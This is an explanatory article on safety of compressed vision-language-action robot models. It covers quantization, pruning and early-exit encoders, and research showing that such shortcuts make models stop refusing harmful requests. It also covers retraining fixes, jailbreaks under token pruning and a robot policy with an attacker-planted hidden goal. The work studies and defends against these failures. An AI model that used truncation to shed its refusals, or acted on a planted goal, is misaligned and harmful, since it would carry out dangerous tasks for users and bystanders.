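# Safety of vision-language-action models run with truncated perception on edge hardware

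## What a vision-language-action model is and how it is cut down to fit a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the name to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google started with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and outputs text, and trained it further to output strings of numbers that a robot arm could carry out as movements. RT-2 was too big for the robot's own computer, so it ran in a data centre and sent its commands over the network.

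Many machines cannot work that way. *Don't Run with Scissors* (Jabbour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists mines, disaster zones and offshore platforms among the places where a connection is too unreliable or too slow for control. A robot there has to compute everything on board, on edge hardware, which is a small computer with little memory that draws on the same battery as the motors. To fit a VLA onto it, developers compress the model or shorten its computation. The full model is the uncompressed network, run to its last layer. The deployed model is the version that runs on the robot, drone or car. Developers who tested the safety of the full model therefore tested a network that the machine does not run.

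### From a camera frame to a movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of the same name with about 7 billion parameters. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published attacks and defences for VLAs use this model as their main target, so it makes a good worked example. Suppose the instruction is "put the eggplant in the pot".

The camera delivers one frame of 224 by 224 pixels. The image encoder, a stack of layers, divides the frame into 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and computes a vector for each patch. OpenVLA runs two encoders side by side. SigLIP, which learned by matching pictures to text, contributes mostly information about what things are, and DINOv2 adds finer spatial detail. The model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end, leaving 256 vectors called visual tokens (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*,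 2025). A small network called the projector then converts these tokens into the format the language part uses for words.

The language backbone, here Llama 2, processes the visual tokens and the words of the instruction as one sequence. Its attention layers can combine the word "eggplant" with the patches that show the eggplant. The model then predicts the next token, as a chatbot does, but OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least used entries of the vocabulary with movement values. Seven of these tokens make one command: three for shifts along the axes, three for rotations, and one for the gripper. Each token stands for one of 256 equal bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. If those percentiles were −2 and +2 centimetres for one axis, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide.

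The arm carries out the command, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle starts again. OpenVLA uses only the current frame, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) states, so it cannot use earlier images to fill in what it misses in this one. Other VLAs differ mainly in the action head, the last part of the model. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor, outputs continuous numbers through a small extra network. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, turns random noise into a movement over several steps. Many models also output a chunk of future movements at once, which the robot carries out without using a new image.

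### Where safety training acts

Developers train a VLA in stages. The encoder and the backbone first learn from images and text taken from the internet. The second stage is imitation of robot demonstrations, with a loss of the form

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, l)

where oₜ is the observation at step t, l the instruction, aₜ the demonstrator's movement and π_θ the probability that the model gives to that movement. The loss falls when the model moves as the demonstrator did. It contains no term for whether anybody should have followed the instruction.

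Safety training teaches a chatbot to write refusals, but most VLAs have no way to output one. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested how much of the underlying knowledge survives robot training. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of two model families to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. The classifiers were almost perfect on the original language and vision-language models. After robot training, their AUROC (where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance) dropped by 0.27 in one family and 0.20 in the other for instructions that only implied the harm. Karne and Balaji note that the information may still be there in a form that a linear classifier misses. Even so, the uncompressed model is already an imperfect baseline.

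Safety training can also target the robot's movements directly. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate from images whether the robot is still in a region where it can safely stay. The robot is trained to pursue the task inside that region and to recover near its edge. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds training demonstrations in which the arm receives a hazardous instruction, approaches the workspace and then returns to its home position. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the language-model layers and the action head so that the robot holds still when it recognises a prohibited task.

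Safety training makes small changes to particular weights, and compression methods that round or delete weights in the language backbone act on those same weights. Methods that shorten the image encoder leave those weights untouched but feed them vectors unlike the ones they were trained on.

### The memory arithmetic

OpenVLA has roughly 7.5 billion weights, which take up 15 GB at 16-bit precision (2 bytes each). The Jetson Orin NX, a common robot computer made by NVIDIA, has 8 to 16 GB of memory, which the model shares with the operating system, the camera drivers and every other process on the robot. Jabbour and colleagues report that OpenVLA fails to load on it. They also put the Orin NX's computing power at 4.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 4,500 trillion for one NVIDIA B200, a data-centre chip.

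At four bits, each weight takes half a byte, so 7.5 billion weights take 3.75 GB. Measured memory use is higher. The table compares calculated memory with what OpenVLA's developers measured on a slightly smaller variant, which has a single image encoder and about 7.2 billion weights. It also gives that variant's success over 80 runs of real-robot tasks.

| Precision | Bytes per weight | 7.5 billion weights alone | Measured memory, smaller variant | Tasks completed |
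|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 15 GB | 16.8 GB | 71.3% |
| 8-bit | 1 | 7.5 GB | 10.2 GB | 58.1% |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 3.75 GB | 7.0 GB | 71.9% |

Part of the gap is working memory for intermediate results, and part comes from components that developers leave at higher precision. For example, developers who follow the Jetson AI Lab instructions for running OpenVLA quantize the language model but keep the image encoders at 16 bits. With 0.6 billion encoder weights at 2 bytes each and the other 6.9 billion at half a byte, the weights alone take up 4.65 GB. A measured 7 GB fits comfortably on the 16 GB board but leaves 1 GB on the 8 GB board for everything else the robot does.

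### The savings, one by one

**Quantization** stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen levels, so the software gives each small block of weights a shared scale. It then rounds each weight to the nearest level, which changes nearly every weight a little. In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA at 32 bits and then converted it to 4 bits.

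**Pruning** sets some of a model's weights to zero or removes them. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda also considers how large a weight's input usually is on sample data. Scattered zeros save little time on a graphics chip, so NVIDIA's hardware supports the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. For example, the group (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). The chip skips the zeros but has to store the position of each remaining weight, which takes 2 bits, so a group of four 16-bit weights shrinks from 64 bits to 36. If every layer followed the pattern, OpenVLA's 15 GB would become about 8.4 GB. Results vary greatly with what developers remove. *EfficientVLA* (2025) reports that success at picking up a Coke can rose from 91.3% to 94.0% after 36% of the parameters were removed. But the policies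 that Jabbour and colleagues pruned in the 2:4 pattern largely stopped completing tasks and broke safety conditions more often.

**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a large one. Williams and colleagues built on a distilled VLM with 256 million parameters, about a thirtieth of OpenVLA's count. At 4 bits per parameter, the distilled VLM takes up about 128 MB. They measured how fast it ran and left task success for later work. A distilled model shares no weights with the large one it imitates, so an engineer can compare only their outputs, not their layers.

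**Early exit** stops computation at an intermediate layer and uses that layer's output in place of the usual layer's. **Layer skipping** omits layers along the way. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives examples of both fixed and adaptive schemes. SmolVLA always cuts its VLM at half depth, while DeeR-VLA sets the depth at run time, exiting once the actions predicted at successive depths agree. A fixed cut produces one new model to test, but an adaptive cut produces several, and the scene in front of the robot determines which one runs.

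**Visual token pruning** discards some of the image's tokens before or during computation. This saves a lot of computation because attention compares tokens in pairs, so the work grows with the square of their number (*Token Expand-Merge*, 2025). Going from 256 tokens to 56 reduces the number of pairs from 65,536 to 3,136. *EfficientVLA* kept 56 visual tokens and 22 language layers, which cut computation by 71.1% and lowered average success by 0.6%. Most methods choose the tokens after the encoder has processed the whole image, but *ActPrune* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) chooses before the encoder runs. In the view from the fixed camera, it keeps the patches along the gripper's expected path and some that help preserve the meaning of the scene. Because it selects patches for the task, it might not keep those that show a hand reaching in from the side.

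Heavier token pruning makes the model worse at its tasks. With 87.5% of the tokens discarded, the method in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) averaged 42% accuracy, and the best competing method averaged 35%. Lighter pruning can still make the robot's motion less smooth. In tests of the VLA π0.5, *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency* (2026) found that removing 12% of the tokens doubled the average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and that removing 78% nearly quadrupled it. Someone standing beside the arm might notice the jerk, even though a count of completed tasks doesn't measure it.

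Visual token pruning and early exit from the image encoder both reduce how much of the camera image the model processes. The term truncated perception covers these and any other compute-saving method with the same effect. Developers often combine several such methods in one deployed model.

### Semantic and physical safety

Robot safety used to mean limits on force, speed and distance. *LEASH* (2026) observes that such limits take no account of what an action means. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for the many common-sense rules that nobody can list in full, such as not putting soft toys on a hot stove or serving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy. For a model under test, semantic safety means recognising that an instruction or a plan is harmful and declining it. Physical safety means moving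 without collisions, excessive force or other damage.

A robot can move safely while doing something dangerous, as when an arm sets a phone down gently on a lit cooktop without exceeding any force limit. It can also avoid a prohibited goal and still move unsafely. Liu and colleagues found this when they tested ways of suppressing a prohibited task. In one experiment, they took a policy in which an attacker had planted a hidden goal and applied a method that lowers the probability of unwanted actions. The robot never reached the attacker's goal again, so the policy would have seemed perfectly safe if judged by that alone. But the robot still dropped things or caused other physical incidents in 22.5% of runs, and its commands hit the limits of what the controller accepts in every run.

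Developers increasingly assign semantic safety and physical safety to different components. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends a separate reasoning model for semantic safety and low-level controllers for collisions and force. A compressed VLA may then be responsible for only some of these safety functions, but someone has to know which ones.

### Loss of competence and loss of alignment

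Compression can also do harm by reducing a robot's competence or its alignment, and these losses call for different remedies. A robot that has lost competence can't control its movements well, so it misses the cup or knocks over the one beside it. A robot that has lost alignment still moves accurately, but towards something it should have left alone. Lost competence mostly threatens physical safety, and lost alignment semantic safety, but the categories overlap because a clumsy robot may also misread a scene.

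Ordinary tests confuse inability with caution because they count completed harmful tasks, so a robot that cannot complete anything scores zero. Karne and Balaji gave robots everyday kitchen tasks in simulation and attached a reason, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. π0.5 completed the task in 95 to 97% of runs whether the reason was harmful or harmless. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of 560 runs, but harmless reasons stopped it too, so the result is not evidence of caution. It had been trained only on the bare task sentence, and the extra words made it fail.

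Chen and colleagues designed *HazardArena* to remove this confusion. Each hazardous scene has a harmless twin that requires the same movements. For example, the robot inserts a plug into a harmless slot in one scene and an object into a power socket in the other. They also record whether the robot engaged with the task, reached the point just before the damage becomes irreversible, and finished. On the socket task, one model finished slightly less often than another (34% against 36%) because it fumbled, even though it reached the critical point far more often (62% against 46%).

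On a real robot arm, π0 trained only on harmless demonstrations completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of their hazardous counterparts, a hazardous-to-harmless ratio of 0.86. Adding refusal demonstrations changed the rates to 47.4% and 0.4%, a ratio below 0.01. A test of compression should track this ratio. If pruning cut the first policy's rates to 11.5% and 9.9%, hazardous completions would fall by three quarters, but the ratio would still be 0.86 and the policy would be no better aligned. Retraining it to restore its skill would also bring back the hazardous completions.

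### Why the evidence does not carry over by itself

The full model and the compressed model deployed on the robot both map an input (a frame, an instruction, perhaps the joint positions) to a movement, but for some inputs their movements differ. Tests of the full model can support a statement such as "in scenes like these, the full model violates a safety condition in at most 2% of runs". They cannot show which inputs the compressed model handles differently, or whether those include the dangerous ones. High average agreement between the models does not rule out differences on dangerous inputs, because harmful instructions and near-collisions are rare in the data developers usually use to check a compressed model.

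Each movement a robot makes changes the next image its model receives, so small differences between g and f can build up, which is largely not a problem for chatbots. If g places the gripper two millimetres from where f would have put it, the next frame is slightly different too, and after fifty steps g may face situations that never came up in any test of f. Slow decisions can also reduce performance. The 8-bit OpenVLA in the table chose the correct tokens about as often as the 16-bit version when its developers checked both on recorded data. On the robot, it completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks. The developers attribute this to its speed, since it made only 1.2 decisions a second with a controller built for five.

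Evidence about f therefore applies to g only with a further argument. That argument could rest on new tests of g, a safeguard outside the model that works whatever g outputs, or a bound on how far g's behaviour differs from f's. For example, if f always keeps the gripper at least 5 centimetres from a person, and g never strays more than 1 centimetre from f's path over a whole run, then g keeps the gripper at least 4 centimetres away. There is no such margin when the model should decline an instruction, because it either picks up the knife or leaves it, and a small change in the weights can be enough to change the decision.

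## Leaving the image encoder early: an experiment on chat models

A model can also stop refusing harmful requests without any change to its weights. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, demonstrated this with three open vision-language chat models (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision). They changed only which layer of the image encoder supplied the visual tokens. In their printed examples, models that refused harmful requests with the usual layer answered them when the tokens came from an earlier layer. They call this the ICET vulnerability, for "Image enCoder Early-exiT". None of the three models controls a robot, but LLaVA-1.5 has the same parts in the same order as OpenVLA: an image encoder, a projector and a language backbone.

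### Normal inference and exit at layer l

LLaVA-1.5 uses a 24-layer image encoder called CLIP and a 32-layer language model called Vicuna-7B. Its developers trained the language model on the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer, layer 23, which makes that the default. Let x_I be the image, e_T the embedded text of the request, E^l the first l layers of the encoder, P the projector and π the language backbone. With L as the default layer, normal inference is

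e_L = E^L(x_I),  y = π(P(e_L), e_T)

and exit at layer l is

e_l = E^l(x_I),  ŷ = π(P(e_l), e_T)

The text, the projector and the backbone stay the same. Every encoder layer outputs the same number of vectors of the same length, so the projector can take the output of layer 12 instead of layer 23 without causing a software error.

Bachu and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to the backbone's training. Instruction tuning and safety training both used vectors from the default layer. Vectors from layer 12 differ from these, and the backbone's attention layers mix them with the words of the request, so the internal activations for the words shift too. The combined activations are out of distribution, in a region where the model never learned to refuse. The model can often still write a fluent answer because it was trained on so much text.

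The lay summary of *Layer-wise Alignment* instead says that the model stops midway through its reasoning, before its safety mechanisms apply. ScienceBlog's *UCR Team Teaches Slimmed AI To Refuse Harmful Prompts* quotes Amit Roy-Chowdhury, one of the researchers, as calling some of the skipped layers essential for preventing unsafe outputs. The experiments don't fit this account well. Exiting the encoder early leaves all 32 layers of the backbone running, and Bachu and colleagues later restored many refusals by retraining only the backbone, with the encoder layers still skipped. Those layers can't have been essential for refusing a harmful text. They might matter more when the danger is in the image, as when a robot has to notice that a cooktop is lit.

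A stricter test of the out-of-distribution account would be to feed the backbone random vectors of the same size that don't come from any image. If refusals dropped just as much, unfamiliar input would be enough to explain the effect.

### What the measurements show

Each test paired a harmless image with a harmful text. For their custom set, Bachu and colleagues drew ten requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful prompts, in categories such as weapons, drugs and sexual harassment. They chose pictures at random, such as a television, an aeroplane and a city skyline, and added a short phrase that loosely tied each request to a picture. Another test set combined AdvBench requests with everyday photographs from the COCO collection.

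The main judge was Llama Guard, a language model that classifies a question and its answer as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged unsafe. Bachu and colleagues also used an automatic toxicity score, three human volunteers, and a reward model that scores safer answers higher. To check whether the model was still useful, they measured its accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of ordinary questions about images. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 before any retraining. All rows except the last use the custom set.

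| Average over exits at | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Llama Guard | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Attack success, human raters | 29.5% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| Toxicity score (higher is worse) | 8.2 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Reward score (higher is safer) | 0.57 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy on ordinary image questions | about 25% | about 47% | about 74% |

The earliest exits are the most dangerous by Llama Guard's ratings but the least harmful by the other three measures. The likely reason is broken text. Bachu and colleagues note that early exits sometimes produce incomplete or incoherent answers, and that Llama Guard once labelled a lone Cyrillic letter unsafe. In one of their examples of a harmful response, Llama 3.2 with an exit at layer 5 was shown a television and given a request about drug equipment. It described a photograph of a person holding a pipe.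 The model misread the picture and gave no instructions, which is closer to a loss of competence than a loss of alignment.

The human ratings are better evidence on this point, but there are few of them. Three volunteers each rated 200 outputs without knowing which layer had produced them, and they agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the outputs divide evenly among three layer groups, two test sets, and the models before and after retraining, each percentage is based on about 17 outputs. A rate of 66% then has a margin of error of roughly 23 points. On the COCO set, the volunteers rated 39.7% of answers harmful for the early group, 83.3% for the middle group and 64.4% for the late group. The early group also had the lowest rate on the other test set, but there the late group had the highest.

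None of these averages shows how much harm the early exit adds, because that requires the rate at layer 23, the default, which Bachu and colleagues plot without printing a number. They do report that the model is more vulnerable at intermediate layers than at the default one. The late group makes the comparison harder because it includes the default layer. Its eight Llama Guard rates add up to 388 percentage points, so the other seven layers average at most 55.4%, and only if layer 23 never gave an unsafe answer. A higher rate at layer 23 would lower that average and raise the baseline, making the increase smaller.

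### Would anyone deploy these exits?

A model that answers only a quarter of ordinary image questions correctly is of little use on a robot, however it responds to harmful requests. The 75.4%, the most striking figure in the table, therefore matters much less in practice. The middle exits, with 47% accuracy, are not much better. Developers could plausibly ship a model that exits late, where average accuracy is 74% and the volunteers judged about two thirds of the answers harmful.

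The late group also combines dissimilar layers. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) compared the outputs of CLIP's layers and found three clusters of similar layers: 1 to 12, 13 to 20 and 21 to 24. Layers 17 to 20 therefore belong to the middle cluster, although Bachu and colleagues count them as late. Their printed examples of harmful LLaVA-1.5 answers come from layers 17, 18 and 19 in the middle cluster and layer 22 in the last. These examples do not show how often each layer fails, and the group average would hide even a large difference between layers 18 and 22.

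A late exit saves little computation in a model of this kind. Stopping at layer 18 instead of 23 skips 22% of the encoder's work, but the encoder has about 0.3 billion weights and the backbone about 7 billion, so the exit saves about 1% of the computation needed to process an image. In OpenVLA, whose two encoders make up 8% of its weights, skipping the same share of encoder work would save just under 2%. The incentive to exit early is greater in small robot models, where the encoder is a larger share of the total.

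Developers also have little reason to move to a single earlier layer for the sake of quality. In the same comparison of CLIP layers, the second-to-last layer was consistently strongest across models of 1.4, 2.7 and 7 billion parameters, though not on every task. Bachu and colleagues instead point to a trend towards combining several layers, which also gives the backbone vectors that its safety training may not have covered. Their experiment used standard models with the image encoder's output taken from an earlier layer, not models slimmed down for phones and cars, although ScienceBlog presented the finding as a danger of such models.

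### Retraining for a chosen exit

Bachu and colleagues repaired the models with layer-wise PPO (L-PPO). It adapts proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method for training chatbots on human preferences. The procedure begins with a reward model r, trained on pairs of answers to the same request x, where people preferred y⁺ to y⁻. Its loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training on the vision-language model then repeats these steps:

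1. Choose an exit layer l, take a harmless image and a harmful request, and compute e_l with the encoder and projector frozen.
2. Let the current model write an answer y from P(e_l) and e_T.
3. Score the answer with the reward model and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which protects its general ability. Call the result R.
4. Subtract V, a second network's estimate of the reward to expect in this situation. The difference A = R − V is positive if the answer was better than expected.
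5. Compute K, the probability of y under the updated model divided by its probability under the previous version, and minimise max(−K·A, −clip(K, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A). The clip function keeps K within the stated limits.
6. Improve the estimate V and start again.

The clipping in step 5 keeps each update small. Suppose A is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. Making the answer 10% more likely gives a loss of −0.55. Making it 50% more likely would give −0.75 without clipping, but clipping holds the loss at −0.6, so increases beyond 20% in one round don't lower it further. Ordinary PPO uses the same steps with e_L in place of e_l. Bachu and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the backbone (a method called LoRA), so the training could run on two to four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

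They compared L-PPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy safe answers word by word. Llama Guard gave these attack success rates on the custom set:

| Exit layers | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Layer-wise PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 51.2% | 45.2% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 69.0% | 47.5% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 45.2% | 21.3% |
| Average | 64.6% | 55.1% | 38.0% |

On another test set, L-PPO lowered the average from 50.6% to 10.5%. The improvement on the custom set was larger in the human ratings than in Llama Guard's, with the human-rated figure falling from 50.2% to 16.7%, and from 66.0% to 12.7% for the late exits. Accuracy on ordinary image questions barely changed. The models also did not become overcautious, as their average refusal rate on 150 harmless prompts written to sound suspicious went from 4.7% to 4.0%.

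Retraining helps substantially, but a fifth of the harmful requests still succeed at the late exits, according to Llama Guard, and these exits are the ones most worth deploying. In one example at layer 17, the retrained model still answered a drugs request with a list of steps, though the list was shorter.

### Why the theorem covers only the trained layer

Bachu and colleagues support L-PPO with a theorem from earlier policy-gradient research, which improves a model by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities of its outputs. In the form that Schulman and colleagues gave it in 2015, and with the exit layer written in, the theorem is

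J_l(π′) ≥ S_l(π′) − C·D

J_l(π′) is the average reward of the updated model π′ when it reads vectors from layer l. S_l(π′) is an estimate of that reward based on situations the old model encountered. D is the largest divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities, and C is a constant. With no update, D is zero and the two sides are equal. An update that raises the right-hand side above the old model's reward therefore also raises the true average reward, so a training run that makes only such updates never makes the model worse at layer l.

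The formula includes only rewards at layer l. If developers train at layer 18, the theorem bounds J₁₈ and contains no term for J₁₂ or for J₂₃, the default. Training changes the one backbone that takes input from all of these layers, so rewards at the other layers can rise or fall. Neighbouring layers produce similar vectors, so some of the benefit may spread to them, but the theorem does not show that it will.

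Even at the trained layer, the guarantee covers only the reward model's average score, which can rise while some harmful answers remain. It also assumes updates that respect the bound exactly, but PPO's clipping only approximates such updates.

The lay summary describes a model that learned to refuse from the outputs of multiple layers, but the appendix specifies that L-PPO aligns the model layer by layer. Bachu and colleagues leave training for all layers at once to future work because it might weaken the protection at each layer and make the model less useful. A developer can train for one fixed exit, but a robot that chooses among several would need a separate set of add-on weights for each, or a training method that covers them all.

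### Later work on shortened models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest follow-up on training for many depths used text-only models. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that pass their internal state through the same block of weights several times. Running fewer loops saves time without changing any weights, but the final layer then receives a less processed state, much as LLaVA's backbone does after an early exit.

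Azizi and colleagues discarded garbled answers before judging the rest, which avoids the problem with Llama Guard described above. They also reported the full-depth rates. One model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, kept 89% of its accuracy on school maths problems when they cut its loops from four to two, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Even after one loop, a linear classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the model's internal state almost as well as at full depth (an AUROC of 0.967 against 0.986), so the information was still present but no longer led to a refusal.

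They then tried the kind of training that Bachu and colleagues had left open, choosing the depth at random for each training example. In Huginn-0125, a model built for about 32 loops, this kept the rate of harmful responses at or below 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32. After standard safety training at full depth, the rate had been 19.4% with four loops. The smaller model Ouro-1.4B still refused 58.5% of harmless requests at its shallowest setting, one loop, although standard training was worse at 86.5%. Its maths accuracy at full depth did not change.

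Ordinary language models, whose layers each have their own weights, behaved differently in the same study. When Azizi and colleagues removed 2 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, the model lost competence faster than alignment, keeping 62.5% of its maths ability and 89.4% of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) seems to contradict this. Li and Harris tested two methods that skip layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also an ordinary model, and found that harmful responses rose from 8.3% to 41.7% with one and 31.3% with the other. The results probably differ because Azizi and colleagues only removed layers, whereas the skipping methods used extra components trained to preserve the quality of the output. That training restored the model's ability to answer but not its refusals. A company preparing an early-exit model would do similar training.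 Bachu and colleagues tested exits without it, so their results may understate the danger at depths where the model currently produces nonsense.

Li and Harris added safety feedback to the training of the component that decides which layers to skip. This lowered the rate of harmful responses from 41.7% to 30.2%, still more than three times the full model's rate. They also found that restoring a skipped layer sometimes made answers less safe, so a developer cannot assume that exiting slightly later is safer.

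There are conflicting results on visual token pruning, the other main form of truncated perception. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) found that discarding image tokens makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. It attributes this to pruning upsetting the balance of attention, which gives the malicious content too much weight. Restoring some harmless background tokens cut attack success by up to 62%. Pruning rules that keep only the patches relevant to a robot's task would tend to discard these tokens. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) reports the opposite effect. Until someone runs both sets of attacks on the same models at the same pruning rates, developers can't predict the direction of the change and have to measure it.

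### From chat answers to robot movements

Bachu and colleagues did not test robots or physical actions, and their models were not trained for early exit. Each of these gaps limits what the result implies for VLAs. Most VLAs cannot write a refusal, so an early exit can only remove caution that developers have trained into their movements. Policies such as DeeR-VLA exit from the language backbone, not the image encoder, so they skip some of the layers that learned to refuse.

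Accuracy on image questions is a poor guide to physical safety. A model may need only a rough impression of a scene to identify a hotel room, but controlling a robot arm requires locating the table's edge to within a few millimetres. An early exit that barely lowers a chat model's accuracy could therefore still make a robot clumsy.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on the matched scenes of *HazardArena*, which pair hazardous tasks with harmless twins. They would test a VLA with refusal training at the default layer and at each candidate exit. Suppose that at the default layer the arm completes 47% of the harmless tasks and 1% of the hazardous ones. If the rates at layer 18 were 40% and 35%, the model would have kept most of its skill but would no longer reliably refuse hazardous tasks. Rates of 3% and 2% would show only a loss of skill. Recording collisions and contact forces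 in the same runs would show whether the early exit also made the arm's movements more dangerous.

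## Pruned and quantized vision-language models that refuse less

Pruning or quantizing the image encoder or the projector changes the vectors that reach the language model, as early exit does. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh et al., 2026) compares pruning and quantization on BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5-7B, two VLMs that answer questions about images. Only the encoder and the module that connects it to the language model were compressed. In one version, Wanda pruning removed half of the weights in these parts, and in the other, quantization reduced each weight to 4 bits.

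Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, |W_ij|·‖x_j‖, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with an input of about 2 scores 1, while a weight of 0.1 with an input of about 20 scores 2, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first. Accuracy on three sets of image questions fell by 5.4 to 7.7 percentage points after pruning and by 1.8 to 3.4 points after quantization.

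### Circuits and features

Elluru and colleagues used activation patching to find out which components each version relied on. They ran the model on a picture with a question, such as what colour a ring is, and saved every component's activations. Then they ran it on an altered picture with a different answer, but replaced one component's activations with the saved ones. If this moves the model back towards the original answer, that component matters for the task. The components that matter most and the connections between them form a circuit.

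They also trained a crosscoder, a small network that takes the activations of the original and compressed encoders together as input. It breaks them down into one shared list of features, which are recurring patterns in the activations. For each feature, it learns one direction in the original encoder and one in the compressed encoder. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

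| Compressed version compared with the original | BLIP-VQA, pruned | BLIP-VQA, 4-bit | LLaVA, pruned | LLaVA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the 25 most important components | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on their ranking (1 = identical) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Overlap of the 25 least important components | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Share of features found in both versions | 98% | 64% | 92% | 76% |
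| Average cosine similarity of shared features | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps the circuits but rotates and weakens the features, while quantization reroutes the circuits but leaves the surviving features better aligned. They attribute this to how each method changes the weights. Wanda, the pruning method, keeps the connections that carry the most signal, so components keep their roles, but it limits error only within each layer, so errors accumulate across layers. Quantization shifts nearly every weight slightly, which is enough to reorder components of similar importance.

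"Reroutes" may be too strong. An overlap of 0.80 means the two lists of 25 share about 22 components, so quantization kept the most important ones at least as well as pruning did. The large differences are in the ranking and in the least important components. The feature comparison is also weaker for LLaVA, because the crosscoder read the encoder's last layer, while LLaVA's language model takes its input from the layer before.

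### Refusals on VLMSafe-420

The questions about colours and sizes had nothing to do with refusing. For that, Elluru and colleagues switched to a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, and built a test called VLMSafe-420. It contains 420 harmful inputs, each matched with a benign one:

- 226 text pairs keep the image and change the request. One asks how to hurt someone with the items in the picture, and its twin asks what the items are.
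- 150 image pairs keep a neutral request, such as to describe the picture, and replace a harmful scene with a harmless one.
- 44 typographic pairs put harmful text inside the image.

The paper describes the pruning in this test as global, so it probably reached the language layers too. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was coherent.

| Version of LLaVA-1.6-13B | Coherent refusal | Incoherent refusal | All other answers, counted as compliance |
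|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

At 50% pruning, coherent refusals fell by 17 points, but compliance also fell, by about 5 points. This was mainly a loss of competence, because much of what the model lost was the ability to write a proper refusal. The 30% pruned and 4-bit versions came closer to losing alignment, because they still wrote coherent text and complied more often. However, they complied with only about 14 and 13 more of the 420 inputs, respectively, and chance could produce increases that small.

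The refusal rate makes the uncompressed model look worse than it is. On the image pairs, the model usually described the harmful scene, as the neutral request asked, and the scoring counts this as compliance. If it refused none of those 150 inputs, its 164 refusals amount to 61% of the other 270. The image pairs are still the most interesting part for a robot, because what the camera shows can make an ordinary instruction dangerous.

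Like the harmless scenes in *HazardArena*, the benign twins provide a baseline. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful inputs alone, so the useful quantity is the gap

D = R_harmful − R_benign

where each R is a refusal rate. A model that refuses 40% of both has a gap of zero. Matching the pairs matters because the two inputs then differ in one element, so the gap cannot come from harmful requests being longer or having stranger pictures.

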